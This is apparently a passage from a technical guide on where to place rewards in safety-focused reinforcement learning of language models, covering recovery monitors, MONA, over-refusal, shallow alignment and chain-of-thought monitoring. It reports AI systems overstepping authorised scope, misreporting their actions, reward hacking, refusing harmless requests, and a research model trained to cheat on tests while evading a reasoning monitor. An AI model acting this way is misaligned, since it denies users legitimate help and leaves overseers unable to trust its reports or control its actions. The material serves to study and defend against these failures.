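Pandya and colleagues train on the discounted worst-step equation from "Combining scores from different moments", with a discount of 0.99 at EOS tokens and 1 at all others. Later failures are therefore discounted once per action, regardless of the action's length. For driving, they use the reach-avoid version because the car must also reach its destination.

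ReGuard is a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Its output for each possible next token estimates the worst margin the agent can still achieve after choosing that token, rather than how likely the token is. The training method, *Q-learning*, moves each estimate towards the right-hand side of the equation. There is no drift penalty, because it would shift the estimates and their sign would lose its meaning. To prevent gibberish, ReGuard chooses only among the original model's most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of its probability.

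In use, ReGuard allows the agent's proposed action if that action's estimate is above zero. Otherwise, it substitutes the action with the highest estimate. This *recovery policy* uses the same estimates as the alarm, so the alarm tends to sound while recovery is still possible.

The next table shows how well several models drove a simulated car past two obstacles when they chose every action themselves.

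| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, trained with the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, labels from the upper-bound driver | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| One-step training, scores from a language-model judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

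The two one-step runs trained on an immediate score for each action and did not use later results to adjust the reward for earlier actions. They did very well when the score reflected the action's real consequences and badly when a language model estimated them. An immediate reward can therefore be enough if it accurately predicts an action's consequences, but such predictions are seldom available, and ReGuard learned from outcomes without needing them.

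Every driving action was a single token (left, straight or right), so the experiment doesn't test how to divide credit among the tokens of an action. ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover. It rated as safe 44% of the actions after which its recovery policy failed.

Pandya and colleagues then used the same ReGuard to protect three Llama models of different sizes, and it achieved the highest success rate with each. For comparison, they trained a monitor in the style of Llama Guard to stop the car if it predicted that the very next action would cause a failure. This monitor had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended before the crash, but the cars reached the goal no more often than without it. Replacing the stop with a one-step recovery policy hardly helped, even when that policy drove well on its own, because the alarm came too late for any action to prevent the crash.

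In the shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items before checkout to bring a cart under \$50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and ReGuard's original model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to show much. Success depended only on the total at checkout, so the budget was closer to a terminal objective than an invariant one.

A third test used actions of more than one token, with ReGuard advising a simulated driver in full sentences. Its prompt already contained the correct steering action, so the test measured persuasion more than judgement. When the driver followed only urgent advice, safe arrivals rose from 42.9% to 53.3%.

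The method needs a simulator that reliably detects when something has gone wrong, which Pandya and colleagues call an open problem in many settings. Some invariants also have no natural measure of how close the agent is to violating them. A cart's total can be within \$2 of its limit, but a phone number is either disclosed or not. The margin for a leak would therefore be binary, and ReGuard would have to learn every earlier warning sign from the leaks that follow.

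### Approval without later rewards

Passing later rewards back to earlier turns can also reinforce harmful steps that nobody judged to be a good idea. Suppose the support assistant switches off the call log at turn 2 and issues a forbidden refund at turn 9. The customer is delighted and the final score is high. Ordinary training passes that score back to turn 2 and makes the assistant more likely to switch off the log.

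*MONA* (2025) removes this path. Each step is trained only on its own reward plus an overseer's approval,

$$r^I_t + r^A_t ,$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improved the prospects for the rest of the run. No reward from a later step reaches an earlier one. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. Switching off the log now pays only if the overseer approves of it.

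Approval resembles the potential in potential-based shaping, since both reward progress before the result is known. In shaping, the final result still counts, so it corrects a mistaken forecast. *MONA* gives up that correction because the later reward that would correct the overseer would also reinforce a hidden strategy.

The agent therefore can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. If an odd-looking query at turn 12 is the only way to find the fault, but the overseer sees no point in it, success at turn 60 won't reinforce it. Later penalties don't affect earlier turns either. A promise at turn 2 may make the forbidden refund almost inevitable, but despite the penalty at turn 9, the model won't learn to avoid the promise unless the overseer foresaw the problem.

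The one-step driving runs had much the same structure, and their results suggest how far performance can fall. The success rate was 3.3 points below the upper bound with excellent foresight and 40.8 points below it with a language model as the judge. The agent can still exploit the overseer within a single step by writing something that merely looks useful. *MONA* argues that this trade-off is acceptable because single-step reward hacking is easier to address than a plan spread over many steps.

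### GPT-6.1 Astra and authorised scope

Staying within scope is an invariant objective, meaning that the user must have authorised every action, and finishing the task doesn't excuse an earlier unauthorised one. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it did not stay within scope reliably in tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Mint, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately.

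Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. According to the article, Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

This combination could come from a reward for completed tasks with no penalty for unauthorised steps, a detector that missed those steps, too low a weight on the penalty, or training examples that favoured persistence. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause, and no public account found so far attributes the problem to where rewards were placed. When the earlier GPT-6 Astra improved in this respect, OpenAI described alignment changes ranging from pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning, so outsiders would find it hard to isolate a single cause of the improvement.

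Even whether a new model appears better or worse than its predecessor can depend on the test. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation.

The inaccurate accounts matter for reward design whatever caused them. If the judge reads only the agent's closing report, an agent can raise its score by leaving out an unauthorised call. The safety score should therefore be based on the system's record of calls.

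OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November 2026. According to its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, including those of agents at work, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

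## Testing for the faults that reward placement causes

A model's average reward can rise while its answers get worse, because the reward covers only what the developer thought to include. Some of the faults in those answers come from where the developer places rewards in the response. The average reward doesn't show these faults, so the developer has to measure each one separately.

### Stopping early and padding

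The classifier from the earlier example gives harmless text a risk of 0.002 per token. If the developer subtracts that risk at every token, a 50-token refusal with quality 0.2 gets a reward of 0.1. A full answer with quality 0.9 and length $L$ gets $0.9 - 0.002L$, which is higher only if the answer is shorter than 400 tokens. If a 100-token paragraph contains a warning that adds only 0.1 to the quality, the model gets a higher reward by ending the answer before it, because the paragraph's penalty is 0.2.

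Bonuses have the opposite effect and can encourage filler. Suppose each clean token earns 0.001, and filler lowers the quality score by 0.1 regardless of its length. Filler then raises the total reward once it exceeds 100 tokens, and 1,100 tokens of filler also offset a leak penalty of 1.

Before training starts, a developer can test whether the reward favors longer or shorter answers. The developer can add a harmless paragraph to some of a few dozen finished answers, remove one from others, and recompute the training reward. If the reward changes by more than the quality does, it is rewarding or penalizing length itself. During training, it is useful to plot the length of clean responses to a fixed set of prompts, because an average over all responses can stay flat while some answers shrink to refusals and others fill up with padding.

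Ignoring risks below a threshold removes the break-even length, and so does rewarding only changes in the classifier's score. Both methods work because an extra harmless paragraph then changes only the quality score.

The empty answers in PURE's runs are an extreme case of stopping early, although a per-token price didn't cause them. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses such a price in mathematics. A correct answer of length $|o_i|$ earns $1 - c|o_i|$ and a wrong one earns 0. If $n$ of the $G$ answers in a GRPO group are correct, with an average length of $\bar L$, a correct answer's advantage before division by the standard deviation is

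$$A_i = \Big(1 - \frac{n}{G}\Big) - c\Big(|o_i| - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar L\Big).$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.001 and a group has two wrong answers and two correct answers that are 350 and 850 tokens long. The correct answers earn rewards of 0.65 and 0.15, the group mean is 0.2, and their advantages are 0.45 and −0.05. Training makes the longer correct answer less likely, even though half the group failed. *Think Dense, Not Long* attributes this to the baseline, which compares each correct answer's length with 300 tokens, although the correct answers average 600. If the baseline used 600, the longer answer's advantage would be +0.25.

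The baseline is only part of the cause. Subtracting it doesn't change the direction of the average update, and the pressure to write less comes from the reward itself. Still, the example shows how a penalty of 0.001 points per token can make training discourage a successful response.

### Weak penalties on long responses

GRPO's original loss divides each response's contribution by the length of that response. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets it beside the loss of DAPO, a later variant that divides by the number of tokens in the whole group. With $S_i$ for the sum of PPO's clipped terms over the tokens of response $i$, and $L_i$ for its length, the two are

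$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{S_i}{L_i} \qquad\qquad \text{DAPO: } \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i L_i}$$

Suppose two responses, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000, each leak a phone number and get an advantage of −1. If we leave out the factor $1/G$, each token of the short response gets −0.01 and each token of the long one gets −0.001, so the leak in the long response gets a tenth of the penalty.

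Placing the penalty more precisely doesn't help. If only the 20 tokens of the leaking sentence receive it, their total is −0.2 in the short response and −0.02 in the long one. With a shared advantage, the total over all tokens was −1 in both. A developer who moves from shared to per-token credit and keeps GRPO's division may therefore almost eliminate the safety penalty in long responses.

Researchers have studied this bias in wrong answers to mathematics problems, where the same formula is used. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that the formula favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones. In its experiments, a fine-tuning method that learned from both kinds of answer produced longer outputs than a version that learned only from correct ones.

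Other measurements suggest a small effect. *R²PO* (2026) reports that 100 steps of GRPO lengthened incorrect answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212. Those averages come from 100 grade-school problems, and training changes which problems the model gets wrong. If it learns the easy ones first, its remaining errors will be on harder problems, which have longer answers, even without any bias. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* also found that incorrect answers were longer than correct ones under GRPO with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but harder problems could explain that too.

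According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), length bias matters little in GRPO because good and bad responses contribute about equally to each update. The bias is stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of tokens. Good responses dominate GSPO's updates, and the model's answers keep getting shorter. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only incorrect ones, and the accuracy trends did not change under a version of GRPO that reduces the bias.

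These results cover only average length and accuracy, so they don't show whether a rare leak in a long response is penalized enough. To find out, the developer can group test responses by length and compute the violation rate in each group. If violations disappear from short responses but persist in long ones, the division by length is a likely cause.

DAPO's loss gives every token in a group the same weight, although groups of long responses still get less weight per token than groups of short ones. Dividing by a fixed constant removes that difference as well. But equal weights have a side effect, which follows from an analysis in *Cliff* (2026). Advantages in a group add up to zero, so when each token counts equally, the net push on length has the sign of

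$$\text{average length of good responses} - \text{average length of bad ones}.$$

*Cliff* concludes that GRPO only amplifies whatever link between length and correctness the model's own samples contain. That is reassuring in mathematics, but in safety training the good responses to a harmful prompt are often 50-token refusals and the bad ones 500-token answers, so GRPO amplifies a link between safety and brevity.

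### Refusing harmless requests

A safety score alone can't distinguish a model that refuses only harmful requests from one that refuses everything. A classifier's false alarms even give the second model a higher score. If the classifier flags 2% of good answers, answering a harmless question earns 0.98 on average and refusing it earns 1. The problem is worse with a guard that judges only the prompt.

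Moving the penalty from the end of the sequence to the harmful sentence doesn't stop the model from refusing harmless prompts. The first few words of a response determine whether it is a refusal, and they come before the harmful sentence, so their reward-to-go includes the penalty under either placement. The developer has to include harmless prompts in training and penalize the model for refusing them.

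*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single reward at the last token. Each training prompt is labelled harmful or benign, and a text search checks the answer for phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". A refusal adds a fixed amount to the reward if the prompt is harmful and subtracts the same amount if it is benign. Correct formatting earns a separate reward. On benign prompts, a reward model also scores helpfulness. Answers above the group's average get a bonus, but those below it get no penalty, so that a clumsy but compliant answer never loses reward for its quality.

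| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest (%) | 31.6 → 6.4 | 14.0 → 2.4 | 27.1 → 0.3 |
| Harmless prompts answered, CoCoNot (%) | 88.9 → 91.3 | 88.9 → 91.3 | 96.3 → 93.1 |
| Grade-school mathematics, GSM8K (%) | 69.9 → 74.3 | 79.0 → 70.7 | 76.8 → 79.7 |

Zhang and colleagues claim to have overcome the trade-off between safety and usefulness. The table supports this claim for the first model, but Llama's mathematics score fell by 8.3 points, and the largest model refused 6.9% of harmless prompts, up from 3.7%. That is still better than the 12.7% it refused after training on plain refusals.

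The reward depends on whether the response contains a refusal and how the prompt is labeled, not on whether the answer is harmful. If someone asks how to break into a house and the model suggests calling a locksmith, it gets no credit for a safe answer. If the model refuses a harmless request in unusual words, the text search misses the refusal and the model isn't penalized. A language model could judge both cases better than a text search, but would need more compute.

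Some safety averages hide over-refusal. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports an average, where lower is better, that combines three rates of harmful responses with the rate of refusing harmless prompts. Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on fixed refusals improved this average from 48.2% to 43.9%, even though refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5.2% to 83.6%. The model still responded harmfully to 43.9% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. A developer should therefore report the refusal rate on harmless prompts separately, and include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

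### Safety only in the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi and colleagues, made a related weakness widely known. Ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. A trained model is much more likely to begin with a refusal, but if the response begins some other way, the model continues much as it would have before training. The paper, which studied Gemma and Llama-2 models, links this to several kinds of attack. One of its remedies is a fine-tuning loss that limits changes to the probabilities of the early tokens. This makes it harder for later fine-tuning to remove the refusals, but doesn't extend safety further into the response.

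Reward placement helps explain the weakness. After "I'm sorry, but I can't", almost every continuation is safe. A good critic predicts this, so the advantages of the remaining tokens are close to zero and training changes only the opening. A per-token penalty affects later tokens only if the model sometimes writes harmful text, which it seldom does once it has learned to refuse. As a result, training rarely covers the middle of a harmful answer.

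To teach a model to turn back from an unsafe answer, the developer can start some training responses partway through one and reward the model for changing course. The update should cover only the tokens that the model wrote itself. To test the model, the developer can have it continue unsafe answers from several points and record how often it stops or changes course at each one.

Later work has measured safety by token position. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a staged version called Staged-Competence. The researchers measured how strongly training had suppressed each token in 200 unsafe responses, up to position 128. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, across three models. The staged models were also better at resisting attacks that bypass the opening tokens.

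Training suppressed unsafe text more strongly at all positions. The total suppression score rose about threefold and the score for positions 20 to 100 rose 2.7-fold, so the later positions' share of the effect hardly changed, although the paper describes the result as deeper alignment. The resistance to attacks is better evidence than the suppression scores, because making one unsafe text less likely can also make a different unsafe text more likely.

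While a model continues a harmful answer, its internal state may well encode that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and read the model's internal state at that point. The further the harmful text had gone, the more clearly this state separated harmful responses from harmless ones. The states at the generated tokens gave a much weaker signal, but this probably depends on the kind of classifier, since SingProbe detected most unsafe responses from the states of ordinary tokens. The model seems to have the information it needs to stop but to lack training that connects this information to stopping.

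Zhang and colleagues also claim that AlphaAlign achieves deep alignment, because words such as "illegal" became more likely and words such as "here" less likely. They measured this on the early tokens of responses, where they prompt the model to write its safety reasoning. The measurement shows that responses open differently, but it doesn't cover later tokens.

### Whether to score the written reasoning

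Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before the answer. A developer has to decide whether the safety reward should cover the reasoning too.

There is a reasonable case for including the reasoning in the text that is scored for safety, because it can contain the same dangerous instructions or private data as an answer, and some products show it to users. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, using a safety guard's score between 0 and 1 plus a reward for correct format. In their notation, the response that the guard scores includes the reasoning. The safety average fell from 48.2% to 37.0%, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 45.0% to 45.7%.

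Their own method, ThinkSafe, uses the guard as a filter instead of a reward. The model is told to refuse, writes its own reasoning and refusal, and then trains on the responses the guard accepts. This brought the safety average down to 29.7% in about a seventh of the time, with an accuracy of 44.0%. Removing the reasoning from the training refusals made the safety average worse on DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, for instance from 19.1% to 33.7% on the 8-billion-parameter model. But on Qwen3-0.6B it improved the average slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%.

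Reasoning about safety often helps, but the reward doesn't always have to judge it. In AlphaAlign, the model reasoned about safety before it answered, and the reward checked only the final answer and the format of the reasoning.

The main argument against scoring the reasoning is that developers also use it to catch misbehaviour. If a model writes "I'll make the tests pass without fixing the bug", a *monitor*, usually a second language model that reads the reasoning, can detect the cheating. If training penalises that sentence, the model can stop cheating, or it can keep cheating and stop mentioning it. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues to warn that optimising the reasoning may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

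Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a model in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning, and selected a version that hid its failures well. This version cheated on 86.3% of problems, meaning its code passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The monitor caught 1.4% of these cases.

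They then tried to repair the model with a reward that needs no monitor. The model writes several pairs of reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$ for the same prompt, and pair $i$ receives

$$\frac{1}{|o_i|}\Big[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\Big].$$

Suppose an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the only other sample. The average is 0.5, so the bracket is $\log(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.47. If the output were equally likely after both, the bracket would be 0, because reading the reasoning would not help predict the output. Anwar and colleagues apply this reward only to the reasoning tokens. A separate constraint, applied only to the output tokens, limits how much the model's response to a given piece of reasoning can change, because otherwise the model could raise the reward by inventing a private code.

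| | Cheating (%) | Truly correct (%) | Cheating caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Reward alone | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Reward and constraint | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

Multiplying the columns gives the share of problems with undetected cheating, which fell from about 85% to 17% with the full method. Most of that drop came from less cheating, and the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the cheating that remained. With the reward alone, the share was lower, about 5%, but most of the code failed even the visible tests.

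Penalizing length can also harm the reasoning, even if no grader judges its content. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, and another language model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 in 200 steps. A fix recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. The drop of about 0.3 is modest, but per-token safety penalties that extend to the reasoning also push the model to shorten it.

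The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026. Under one of them, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the frontier scale of the time did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. That is encouraging about reinforcement learning in general, but it doesn't show that a safety penalty on the reasoning would be harmless.

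Even when the reasoning is hidden from the grader, the update still affects it. The reasoning comes before the answer, so its tokens receive the answer's reward-to-go, and reasoning that leads to a penalised answer becomes less likely. AlphaAlign's model learned to reason about safety this way. Hiding the reasoning removes the direct incentive to make it look harmless, but some indirect pressure remains. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives the example of human raters who see the reasoning and whose preferences then shape the reward model.

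The rule is also easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A developer can guard against this by inserting a random string into the reasoning of some test responses and searching for it in everything the graders receive.

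On this evidence, the better default is to score the answer and the tool calls, and to check the reasoning only with monitors that don't affect the reward. If users will see the reasoning, a filter or a rewritten summary can remove harmful details first.

### A test plan

The first four measurements below need a fixed set of held-out prompts that includes harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary tasks. The developer should repeat the first three at several points during training.

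1. Violation rate by position. For each sentence position, divide the number of responses with their first violation there by the number that reached it without one. Raw counts mislead because many responses end early. If 10 of 1,000 responses violate a rule in the first sentence and 8 of the 400 that reach the tenth sentence do so there, the count has fallen but the rate has doubled, from 1% to 2%. Include responses that start partway through an unsafe answer, and report them separately.

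2. Response length. Plot it separately for clean answers, violating answers and refusals, along with the share of responses that hit the length cap.

3. Refusal rate on harmless prompts. With 500 prompts, a rise from 5% to 10% is about three times its standard error, so a set of that size can reveal it. A rise from 5% to 6% would need many more.

4. Advantage by position. Before training, take a few hundred responses in which a person or a strong model has marked the harmful sentence. Run them through the training code and average the advantages by distance from that sentence, after any division by length. The harmful sentence should have a clearly negative value, and the sentences after it should be close to what they would get for quality alone. If every position has the same value, the code has probably added the step rewards into one total.

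5. A comparison run that changes only the placement. One version applies the safety penalty at the end of the harmful sentence, and the other applies the same penalty at the last token. The detector, weights, prompts, loss and number of responses stay the same. Before starting, check that both versions give every stored response the same total reward.

Where the model's reasoning matters for oversight, a sixth measurement is how well a monitor can predict misbehaviour from that reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates this during training and before deployment, and OpenAI has released datasets and code that other developers can use.

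The comparison run is the most expensive item, but one run of each version isn't enough, because results can vary as widely between runs as Kaddour's step counts did. Three of each are a reasonable minimum. The prompts should also provoke violations fairly often. At a rate of 1%, 2,000 responses contain about 20 violations, give or take four or five, too few to detect a fall to 0.8%. At 10%, the same number of responses would clearly show a fall to 7%.

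If both versions reach the same violation rate and one gets there in fewer steps, the placement has reduced noise, as the theory predicts. If they settle at different rates, the cause may be the clipping, the division by length, or an inaccurate critic combined with a low $\lambda$. The developer can then repeat the comparison with $\lambda = 1$ and a fixed divisor to see whether the difference remains.
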